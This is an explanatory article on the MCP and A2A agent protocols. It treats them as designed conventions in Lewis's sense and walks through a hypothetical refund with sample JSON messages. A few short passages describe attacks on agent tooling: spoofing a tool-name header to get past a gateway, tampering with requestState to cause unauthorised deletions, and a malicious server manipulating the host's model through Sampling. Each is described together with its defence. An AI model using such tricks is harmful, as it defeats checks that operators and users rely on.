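# Standard protocols for AI agents and tools as designed coordination conventions

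## What agent protocols are and which coordination problem they solve

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the messages that AI agents exchange with software tools and with each other. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or delegating work, to complete a task. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment request. Most of the discussion since late 2024 concerns two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by the AI company Anthropic, governs how an agent communicates with its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), introduced by Google, governs how agents communicate with each other.

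A language model without tools produces only text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes a model that lists the steps while the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand. The model has no access to the current state of affairs, so it has to guess. Tools spare the user that work, but somebody has to write the code that carries the model's request to the calendar and brings back the answer. The two sides have to match in many small details, down to the name of the function and the format of an error message.

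MCP and A2A borrow much of this from older standards. Both can carry their messages in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. JSON-RPC is a set of rules for calling a function on another computer. The caller sends a JSON message with a method name, parameters and an identifier, and the reply carries the same identifier. JSON Schema is a notation for stating which fields a JSON document may or must contain and what type of value belongs in each. Developers who offer a tool over MCP use it to describe the tool's inputs. In the protocols' specifications, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason.

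### A refund in two steps

In a hypothetical case, a customer writes to an online shop that her jacket arrived torn and asks for her money back. The shop's support agent calls the order-lookup tool with the order number and receives the item, the price and a payment reference. Another company processes the shop's payments and runs a billing agent, so the support agent hands the refund to that agent. The billing agent may pay at once, ask for a photograph of the damage, pass the case to a human colleague or refuse.

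Anthropic designed MCP for exchanges like the lookup, and Google designed A2A for exchanges like the handover. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) say they wanted agents to work together without reducing one to a tool of the other, and to support jobs that can run for hours or days when people are involved. A lookup ends when it returns its answer, but during a refund either side may need to say more.

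The line between a tool call and a handover is not entirely sharp. The payment company could offer "issue refund" as a plain tool, and MCP now has an optional addition, Tasks, for long-running operations. Under the maintainers' Model Context Protocol roadmap, Tasks would eventually become part of the core protocol. The choice between a tool call and a handover is therefore partly the developer's, and depends on how much discretion the other side should have.

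### The arithmetic of integration

Suppose that 20 AI applications each need to reach 50 tools. If every link needs its own code, developers must write and maintain 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. If everyone follows one standard, each application and each tool implements it once, which makes 20 + 50 = 70 implementations. Adding another tool then takes one new implementation instead of 20 new connectors. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this generally as a reduction from n × m integrations to n + m. Agents that deal with one another form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 agents form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs but need only 30 implementations of a common protocol.

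The sponsors of both protocols made this argument. Anthropic complained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that every new data source required its own custom implementation. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts both projects, similarly reported in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) that engineers in supply chains and financial services had to write new code for each pairing of agents built on different frameworks. The Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges some inspiration from the earlier Language Server Protocol, which gave programming editors a standard way to add support for programming languages.

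The figures of 1,000 and 435 are maximums, since few applications need every tool and few agents need to talk to every other agent. The saving also depends on having many parties on both sides. Zhu and colleagues, who propose a protocol for laboratory instruments, cite the A-Lab at Berkeley, an automated materials laboratory whose control software drives 28 devices of 16 types through hand-written adapters. A standard would not reduce the number of connectors for that laboratory alone, because one controller and 16 device types need either 16 custom adapters or 17 implementations of the standard. The gain comes when a second laboratory buys the same instruments and can reuse what the first one wrote. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their case for their protocol is architectural and that they have not yet tested it empirically. The arithmetic here calls for the same caution, since it counts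 connectors but does not measure the labour that goes into each.

### Convention as the solution to a matching game

A standard has this effect by supplying a convention, not by adding computing power or making models more capable. A convention is a regularity that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, when a different regularity would have worked as well. Most later writers start from the analysis in *Convention* (1969) by the philosopher David Lewis, who built on David Hume and on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination.

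Suppose the shop and the payment company each write their half of the refund link without consulting the other. Two message formats would work equally well. Format X puts the order number in a field named "order_id", and format Y puts it in "orderNumber". If both companies choose the same format, the refund request goes through and each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose differently, the receiving program cannot read the message and each gets 0. The table gives the shop's payoff first.

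| | Payment company uses X | Payment company uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop uses X** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Shop uses Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs match those of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), in which two friends want to dine together and do not care at which of two restaurants. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both choosing X is an equilibrium because a shop that moves to Y by itself drops from 1 to 0, and both choosing Y is one for the same reason. The mismatched pairs are not equilibria, since either company would gain by switching. The game therefore has two equally good equilibria in pure strategies (definite choices). Because the payoffs favour neither, two perfectly rational companies that know the whole table can still make mismatched choices.

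If each side picks at random with even odds, both pick X with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and both pick Y with probability 1/4, so the link works half the time. Neither side can improve these odds alone, because any choice matches the other side's random pick with probability 1/2. Agreement is much less likely with more parties. If ten companies choose between two formats in the same way, they all pick the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512.

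Lewis's definition states what has to be true for a population to have escaped this predicament. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in a situation that keeps recurring, is a convention if and only if the following hold in every instance:

1. the members of the population all act as R prescribes;
2. each of them expects the others to do so;
3. their preferences among the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike;
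4. everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is an alternative R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would likewise prefer all to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final definition allows occasional exceptions. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it. Eating is also universal, but it isn't a convention because it has no such alternative.

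A published standard changes what each side expects of the other and leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. Once the shop's developers can read that the field is "order_id" and know that the payment company's developers can read the same page, they have a reason to expect X from the other side, which makes X their own best choice. The success rate rises from one half to 100%, provided that both sides follow the document and implement it correctly. Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, notes that in Lewis's model, precedent (the history of earlier play) determines which option the parties choose. A specification can do the same where there is no history, so two companies that have never exchanged a message may match at the first attempt. This is the main advantage of a designed convention, which somebody writes and publishes before the parties interact, over an emergent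 one, which arises without an author from repeated dealings and only after failures.

### Where the fit with Lewis is loose

Publishing a specification does not make it a convention in Lewis's sense, because the first two conditions concern what people do and expect. There is considerable evidence of uptake for MCP and A2A, though it comes from the projects themselves. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of July reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the protocol's main developer kits, and the Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A. Neither figure measures working exchanges between strangers, since automated rebuilds can inflate a download total and an organisation can back a standard that it hardly uses.

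The third condition holds less well, because companies are seldom indifferent between formats. Each would rather keep the one it has already built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a variant of the restaurant game, in which a match on a player's own favourite is worth 2 to that player, a match on the other's favourite is worth 1, and a miss is still worth 0. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise separately, each picks its own favourite two times in three, so they match only four times in nine and each gets 2/3 on average. A side that simply accepted the other's favourite would get 1. If both agree to follow a common signal, such as a single coin toss, each gets 3/2 on average. A company can therefore have good reason to accept a rival's format as the standard, even if it would have preferred its own. But a standard favours the same side every time, unlike a fresh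 coin toss for each choice, so it matters who writes it.

Some parts of a protocol are more arbitrary than others. The name of a field is almost entirely arbitrary, but a requirement that a server keep track of a continuing session is less so. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped that requirement because developers wanted services that were more reliable and easier to scale. Some philosophers, including Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and this seems the better way to think about protocols. The more arbitrary a rule is, the less it matters which option a standard adopts, as long as it adopts one. When a rule is less arbitrary, a standard can settle on a bad option and keep everyone using it, because no party gains by switching alone.

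Virtually every part of Lewis's account has drawn criticism of this kind, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls the Lewisian framework the received view. Its most important assumption here is that the players have preferences and form expectations about each other. In the matching game above, the players are companies and their developers, who fix the format before any program runs. But a language model can also read an unfamiliar message and adapt its reply on the spot, and to that extent the agent chooses the format instead of the developer. Whether the agent should make that choice is disputed.

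The matching game also describes only part of the refund. Both companies want the request to be readable, but they may well disagree about whether the refund should be paid, and a common format does not by itself remove that conflict.

### From MCP to the current versions

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Google followed on 9 April 2025 with A2A, which Surapaneni and colleagues presented as a complement to MCP. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM had meanwhile released the Agent Communication Protocol, which Caballar and Stryker, in *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, describe as similar to A2A. For a few months, developers who wanted their agents to talk to other people's agents faced something like the matching game, with two standards instead of two formats. In August 2025, IBM's protocol merged into A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation reads the merger as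 a sign that the field was moving towards a single standard, which is plausible, although the Foundation is not a neutral judge.

A2A 1.0, the protocol's first stable specification, appeared in March 2026. The current version of MCP is named after its release date, 2026-07-28, and the maintainers are targeting 30 March 2027 for the next one.

In writing about agents, "ACP" may stand for IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, or the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles purchases through AI assistants. The three are unrelated, and only IBM's merged into A2A.

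### How much to fix in advance

This leaves open how much of the refund a standard should cover. On one view, it should specify only the form of exchanges: how the support agent finds the billing agent, what a request looks like, and how a reply identifies the request it answers. The agents would decide the content of their messages, which would keep the standard small enough for everyone to adopt.

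Others want the standard to specify what messages mean as well. If the support agent sends a refund request for "40", meaning 40 euros, and the billing agent reads it as 40 cents, the refund will be wrong even though the formats matched. Similarly, "accepted" may mean that the payment company has received the request or that it has committed to pay.

Under the third view, agents would settle their own conventions. If the billing agent is unsure whether "40" means euros or cents, it can ask the other agent, and both can use that answer from then on, without a committee having to anticipate the question.

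## How MCP fixes the exchange between an agent and a tool

MCP divides a tool call among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application. In the refund case, it is the shop's support agent, which includes the language model and holds the full conversation. The server is a program that offers tools, here one that the shop's developers have set up to provide access to the order database. The client is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with exactly one server. If the support agent also needs the warehouse system, the host creates a second client for it.

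This division is partly meant to limit what each server learns. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the conversation history stays with the host, and a server receives only the information it needs. The order server would get the order number but not the customer's complaint. But the model writes the arguments of each call, so it could still include more of the conversation than the server needs.

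A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. The order lookup is a tool. A resource is data that the client reads by its address, such as the text of the shop's returns policy. A prompt is a template for a message to the model, such as one for answering complaints about damaged goods.

### Finding out what the server offers

In version 2026-07-28, the client can begin by asking what the server supports:

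```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "server/discover",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "shop-support", "version": "3.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` object holds the protocol version, the name of the client software and the optional features that the client supports. This client declares elicitation, which means that it can put a question from the server to the user. The server replies:

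```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
    "capabilities": {"tools": {}},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
        "name": "order-desk", "version": "1.4"
      }
    },
    "instructions": "Order records of the web shop since 2019.",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
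}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to implement this method but lets clients skip it. The client may treat the reply as fresh for 3,600,000 milliseconds (one hour). The server supplies its own name, "order-desk", and the protocol does not verify it, so clients should not rely on it for security decisions. MCP fixes the name and place of the `instructions` field, which contains free text for the language model. The server's developer decides what to write there, and the model has to interpret it.

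Next, the client sends a request with the method `tools/list`. Every request must carry the `_meta` object, but most of the examples from here on leave it out for brevity. The reply describes each tool:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "lookup_order",
      "description": "Find one order by its number. Returns item, price and payment reference.",
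      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "order_id": {
            "type": "string",
            "description": "Number in the confirmation email, e.g. J-20881"
          }
        },
        "required": ["order_id"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

In the matching game of the previous section, two companies had to choose between "order_id" and "orderNumber". MCP leaves that choice to each server and fixes where the server declares the name (`inputSchema`) and in what notation (JSON Schema). The client learns the name while it is running. Another shop can use "orderNumber" without breaking anything, because the model will find that name in the list and use it. The standard can therefore stay much smaller than a catalogue of every field any shop might need.

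The drawback is that the model has to interpret what each field is for. The schema defines `order_id` as a string, but a courier's tracking number is also a string. Only the plain-English description specifies that the field takes the number in the confirmation email.

### Choosing the tool

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can discover and invoke them based on the conversation. Suppose the order server also offers `search_orders`, with the description "Search past purchases by customer name". The model reads both tools' descriptions to choose between them. `lookup_order` is the better choice if the customer has given her order number, and `search_orders` is better if she has given only her name. MCP has no rule for making this choice and no formal notation for what a tool does, so the choice depends on how well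 the developer wrote the descriptions and how well the model reads them. Optional tool annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data, help little, because clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The host decides which tools the model sees, and it should let a person refuse a call. The messages between client and server don't cover how the host presents the list to the model or how the model reports its choice. Tool names should be unique within one server, but the warehouse server may well have its own `lookup_order`. The host can then add a prefix to each name to tell the tools apart.

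### Calling the tool

Once the model has chosen a tool and filled in the order number, the client sends the call. A remote server receives it as an HTTP request, the same kind of message that a web browser sends:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: lookup_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
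  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "lookup_order",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "J-20881"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "shop-support", "version": "3.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}
    }
  }
}
```

The last three header lines repeat information from the body. Large services put programs in front of their servers, such as load balancers, which spread requests over several machines, and gateways, which decide which requests to let through. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers, such programs previously had to parse the whole JSON body to find out which tool a request was for.

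Because the tool name appears in both the header and the body, a client could write `lookup_order` in the header to get past a gateway that permits only lookups, then call a different tool in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires the server to compare the two names and reject the request with error code -32020 if they differ.

In `_meta`, the version and the client's capabilities are mandatory, and the client's name is a recommendation. The sample call in the July release announcement has only the client's name and version, so developers should not copy it as it stands. The server in the example finds the order and replies:

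```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"item\":\"rain jacket\",\"price\":40,\"currency\":\"EUR\",\"payment_ref\":\"PAY-7713\"}"
    }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "item": "rain jacket",
      "price": 40,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "payment_ref": "PAY-7713"
    },
    "isError": false
  }
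}
```

The same data appears twice because older clients read only the text. MCP fixes the outer fields, and the developer decides what goes inside them. A developer can add an output schema to the tool's definition, and the server's structured data must then conform to it. The schema can require `price` to be a number, but it has no built-in way to state a currency. This developer added a currency field, but another might mention euros only in a description, or not at all.

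MCP separates two kinds of failure. If the client calls a tool that does not exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error, which the model can rarely fix. If the tool exists but the lookup fails, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, such as "No order J-2088. Order numbers have five digits." Clients should pass this explanation to the model, which may then correct the order number and try again. Here too, MCP specifies how the server marks a failure and leaves the recovery to the model.

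### From sessions to self-contained requests

Until the July release, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool. It sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version, capabilities and name, and the two sides agreed on terms that held for the rest of the session. A remote server also issued a session identifier, which the client repeated in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header on every later request. Developers first designed MCP for a single application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a server process on the same computer (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and sessions suited that setting.

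Sessions suited large remote services badly. Suppose the shop runs its order server on three machines behind a load balancer. The first machine opens the session and stores its terms, but the other two have no record of it. If the load balancer picks a machine at random each time, a later request reaches the first machine with probability 1/3, and four later requests all reach it with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. To keep requests from reaching a machine without the session, operators had to set the load balancer to send each client back to the same machine and keep the sessions in a store that all the machines shared. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement lists both measures among the burdens that the redesign removes.

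The July version has neither the handshake nor the session identifier. Each request carries its own version and capabilities, so any of the three machines can answer it. The companies that endorse the change in the release announcement mostly sell cloud hosting or developer tools, and they report easier scaling without publishing measurements. Their reports aren't needed to show that a machine can take any request, since it doesn't need a record of earlier ones.

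Some jobs do need memory. If the customer opens a return and then adds a photograph of the torn sleeve, the server has to know that the two belong together. The recommended method is for the first tool to return an explicit handle, which the model then passes as an ordinary argument to the second:

```json
{
  "name": "add_photo",
  "arguments": {"return_id": "ret_58c1e0", "file": "sleeve.jpg"}
}
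```

The maintainers report that this often works better than hidden session state, because the model can see the handle, reason about it and use it with several tools. They base this on experience and give no figures. They also do not discuss the risk that the model will use the wrong handle. Software used to repeat the session identifier automatically, but MCP has no concept of a handle, so the language model now has to copy the right one into each call. If the customer has two returns open, the model may attach the photograph to the wrong one, and the server will accept it because both handles are valid.

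The redesign also removed a client's ability to resume a reply where it had stopped after losing its connection. According to *Key Changes*, the Model Context Protocol's official changelog, a break now loses the request, and the client must send it again under a new identifier. Repeating a lookup is harmless. But if the shop had also made "issue refund" a tool, the server might have paid the refund just before the connection broke, and the second request would look like a new one. The developer has to make such a tool recognise duplicates, for instance by the payment reference.

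### Questions in the middle of a call

A server sometimes needs more information before it can finish a call. Suppose the order server gives out a payment reference only after the customer has confirmed her postcode. Previously, it could send its own request to the client and keep the original call open until the answer arrived. When the server ran on three machines, this caused the same problem as sessions, because the answer had to reach the machine that was waiting.

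Under the new method, which the specification calls multi round-trip requests, the server ends the call early and returns a question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "postcode_check": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Which postcode did we deliver to?",
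          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"postcode": {"type": "string"}},
            "required": ["postcode"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k1.Zm9yLWRlbW8.81c2"
  }
}
```

The host shows the question to the customer. The client then sends the original call again, with her answer and the `requestState` string attached:

```json
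{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "lookup_order",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "J-20881"},
    "inputResponses": {
      "postcode_check": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": {"postcode": "10115"}
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k1.Zm9yLWRlbW8.81c2"
  }
}
```

The release-candidate announcement spelled the result type "inputRequired" and gave the question a simpler structure. The final version uses `input_required` and the structure above.

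The `requestState` string contains whatever the server needs to continue, so any of the three machines can take the second call. The client must return it unchanged and must not try to read it, but a dishonest client might read and change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. If the server stores its progress as plain text, a client can change "step 1" to "step 2", substitute a different file name, and make the server delete that file as though the user had agreed.

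Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to protect the string cryptographically whenever it affects authorization, access to resources or the logic of the operation. A server must reject a string that fails the check. The check catches altered strings but does not stop a client from sending a valid string twice, so a server that must act only once has to keep a record of the strings it has accepted.

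The standard fixes how a server sends requests to the client and how the client answers. The server can send a request only in reply to a client's call and only in ways that the client has declared it supports, and it has no guarantee of an answer. The protocol doesn't limit the number of rounds. Körbächer advises developers to count them and stop at a sensible maximum, because a faulty server could otherwise keep sending requests forever.

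There is some sign that the change met a real need. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says the company could not easily ask users such questions before because it ran its server without sessions. Supabase now plans to ask for confirmation before a tool creates a paid project or runs a query that would delete data.

### Work that takes minutes or hours

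Some calls take too long for a client to wait with an open connection. If the customer's order is from 2019, the server may have to search an archive for 20 minutes. The Tasks extension, which works only if both sides support it, lets the server reply at once with a receipt:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "tsk_40b7d2",
    "status": "working",
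    "createdAt": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 30000
  }
}
```

The client then sends `tasks/get` with the task's identifier to check progress. A 20-minute search takes about 40 requests at the suggested interval of 30 seconds, although the client can also ask for notifications. A task is always in one of five states: `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. If the server needs the customer's postcode during the search, it sets the state to `input_required`, and the client sends the answer with `tasks/update` instead of repeating the original call.

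Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lets only the server decide whether a call becomes a task. The client can only declare in advance that it can handle one. The host decides what to tell the customer in the meantime, and it has to interpret the task's states carefully because `completed` includes tool calls that ended with `isError` set to true. An archive search that found nothing because the archive was down can therefore still count as completed. `failed` applies only to JSON-RPC errors. A server that acknowledges `tasks/cancel` may still finish the work, which makes little difference for a search but would matter for a payment.

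Tasks also bring back some of the dependence on particular machines the redesign removed elsewhere. The client must put the task's identifier in the `Mcp-Name` header so a load balancer can send the request to the machine that holds the task. According to the extension, tasks typically need this routing to work correctly.

The November 2025 version included tasks in the core protocol as an experimental feature. The maintainers moved them into an extension after production use showed that they needed a redesign. They also dropped the method for listing all tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely tell which tasks a given client should see.

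### When versions do not match

Every request names the protocol version it uses, and the server accepts or rejects each one separately. If the support agent's client used a future version that the order server did not support, the server would reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 6,
  "error": {
    "code": -32022,
    "message": "Unsupported protocol version",
    "data": {
      "supported": ["2026-07-28"],
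      "requested": "2027-03-30"
    }
  }
}
```

The client should retry with a version from the list that it also supports, or tell the user that there is none. According to the changelog, this code and several others were renumbered shortly before the release, so older texts may give different numbers. For example, the Tasks extension gives -32003 for a missing client capability, but the final code is -32021.

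This works only when both programs support the new method. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls such programs "modern" and those that still expect the `initialize` handshake "legacy". A client and a server cannot work together if one is only modern and the other is only legacy. The July release therefore recreated the matching game inside MCP, with the old and new versions in place of formats X and Y. The remedy is for some programs to support both versions, which the specification allows but does not require. A developer who does this has more code to maintain, and much of the benefit goes to others, who can put off their own upgrade. Legacy clients are worst off because they cannot switch to the new version by themselves. A server that is only modern should therefore name the versions it supports when it rejects an `initialize` request, so that the user at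 least learns what went wrong.

### What the maintainers are removing

The July version also deprecates three features, which will keep working for at least a year. Roots lets a server ask which folders or files it should work with, Sampling lets it request text from the host's language model, and Logging lets it send log messages to the client. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argues that the specification should stay "minimal and focused" and that these features take more effort than they are worth. Few clients support Roots or Sampling, and servers can ignore the folders that Roots gives them. Developers already have mature tools for logging. He wants to keep a core of resources, tools and prompts.

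The case is strong for Roots and Logging, since a developer can pass a folder name as an ordinary argument and send logs elsewhere. It is weaker for Sampling. Van Gent attributes the low uptake partly to how hard the feature is to implement, because a client has to arrange human approval and choose a model, so low uptake doesn't show that servers have no use for it. Körbächer considers borrowing the client's model one of the most interesting things servers did with MCP. Under the suggested replacement, the server connects directly to a model provider, which gives its developer more control but means paying for the model. However, Van Gent also points out that Sampling lets a malicious server manipulate the host's model or extract data through it.

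Once Roots and Sampling are removed, elicitation will be the only way for a server to request something from the client during a call. A server that needs a language model will have to supply its own. If that model chooses its own actions, the server would be an agent by any reasonable definition, but over MCP the host would still interact with it only as a tool.

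## How A2A fixes the handover of a task between agents

A2A treats the program on the other side as an agent that makes its own decisions, and it shows the caller almost nothing about how it makes them. When the shop's support agent hands over the refund, A2A does not reveal which language model the billing agent uses, what that agent has stored from earlier cases, which tools it calls or how it plans the work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this opacity among its guiding principles. This suits the payment company, which probably would not want to reveal its fraud checks and can replace its model without telling the shop. But the shop cannot see whether the billing agent ran those checks.

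*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card is a JSON document that describes an agent and how to reach it. A Task is the unit of delegated work, with an identifier, a state and outputs. A Message is one turn of communication between the client, which delegates the work, and the remote agent, which does it. An Artifact is something the work produced, such as a receipt for the refund.

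Messages and artifacts consist of parts. Each part contains exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a file's web address, or structured data in JSON. The support agent could therefore send the photograph of the torn jacket as a file or as a link.

Results belong in artifacts because messages can get lost. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some. If the billing agent said it would refund half the price only in a progress message, the shop might never find out.

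### What the Agent Card contains

The payment company publishes its card at a fixed path on its own domain, here `https://billing.example.com/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so the shop's software needs to know only the domain. The path is almost entirely arbitrary. Until July 2025 it ended in `agent.json`, which worked just as well, but a client that still looks there may now find nothing. A client can also get a card from a catalogue or from its own settings, but A2A has no standard catalogue, so the protocol doesn't help a shop find a payment company.

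```json
{
  "name": "Refund desk",
  "description": "Handles refunds for shops that use our payment service.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Payments",
    "url": "https://payments.example.com"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://billing.example.com/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    },
    {
      "url": "https://billing.example.com/rest",
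      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "shopToken": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json", "image/jpeg"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "refund",
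    "name": "Refund a payment",
    "description": "Checks a refund request and pays it in full or in part.",
    "tags": ["refund", "payment"],
    "examples": ["Refund payment PAY-1002, the vase arrived broken."]
  }]
}
```

`supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses where the agent accepts requests, in order of preference. Each entry names a version of A2A and a binding, which is a way of putting A2A's operations into network messages. The specification defines three bindings: JSON-RPC, gRPC (which calls functions on another computer using compact binary messages), and ordinary HTTP requests with JSON bodies. The client uses the first entry it supports. An agent with several bindings must offer the same functions through each. No particular binding is compulsory, so a client that supports only gRPC could not reach this billing agent, even though both companies follow the standard.

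The `capabilities` field declares optional features, such as streaming and push notifications. If a client asks for one that the card does not declare, the agent must return an error. The agent can also declare that it has a fuller card, which it shows only to clients that have logged in.

`securitySchemes` describes how a caller can prove its identity. The options are an API key, HTTP authentication such as a bearer token, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS certificates. The shop obtains the credentials outside A2A. The example omits another field, `securityRequirements`, which specifies the schemes a caller has to use. The specification's sample card calls this field `security`. A developer who copies the sample may therefore publish a requirement that other programs miss, because they should ignore fields they don't recognise.

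The input and output modes are media types. This agent accepts text, JSON and JPEG photographs, but individual skills can override the defaults. The skills use plain language, keywords and sample requests to describe what the agent can do. Ghumare points out that these descriptions have no formal meaning, so choosing an agent for a task requires either a language model or a routing table that the developer writes.

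A skill also has no counterpart to MCP's `inputSchema`. The card shows that the billing agent accepts JSON, but not whether it expects the payment reference under "payment_ref" or "paymentRef". An MCP server chooses such names itself but must declare them, whereas A2A relies on the billing agent to understand whatever name arrives. A developer can include sample JSON among the `examples`, as the specification's sample card does, but neither agent has to follow it.

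### The refund from request to receipt

The support agent has looked up the order over MCP and has the payment reference. After reading the card, it sends a request to the first address:

```http
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Authorization: Bearer shop-token
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
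      "messageId": "msg-1",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [
        {"text": "Please refund this customer. Her jacket arrived torn."},
        {"data": {"payment_ref": "PAY-7713", "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}}
      ]
    },
    "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
  }
}
```

The role is `ROLE_USER` because A2A uses that label for everything the client sends, even when the client is itself an agent. The billing agent may reply with a plain message and create no task, which would suit a question about how long refunds take. For the refund itself, it creates a task:

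```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "task": {
      "id": "task-9f31",
      "contextId": "ctx-52",
      "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}
    }
  }
}
```

The billing agent always generates the task's identifier. Any task identifier that a client puts in a message must refer to an existing task. The `contextId` groups tasks and messages from the same conversation.

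Without `returnImmediately`, the call would wait until the task ended or needed something from the client. When developers complain that their calls time out, Ghumare suspects this default. The specification's description of `SendMessage` requires an immediate return, but its table of settings makes waiting the default. If the shop's developers follow the first passage and the payment company's developers follow the second, the client may time out while the agent is still working.

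The billing agent finds the payment but wants the order number as well, so it changes the task's status:

```json
{
  "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-2",
    "taskId": "task-9f31",
    "contextId": "ctx-52",
    "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
    "parts": [{"text": "Which order does this payment belong to?"}]
  }
}
```

The support agent already has the number and can answer without asking the customer. It calls `SendMessage` again with the task's identifier, so the billing agent knows which refund the answer concerns:

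```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-3",
    "taskId": "task-9f31",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "The order number is J-20881."}]
  }
}
```

The task goes back to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. Once the billing agent has paid, the task contains a receipt:

```json
{
  "id": "task-9f31",
  "contextId": "ctx-52",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "receipt-1",
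    "name": "Refund receipt",
    "parts": [{
      "data": {"refund_id": "RF-310", "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"},
      "mediaType": "application/json"
    }]
  }]
}
```

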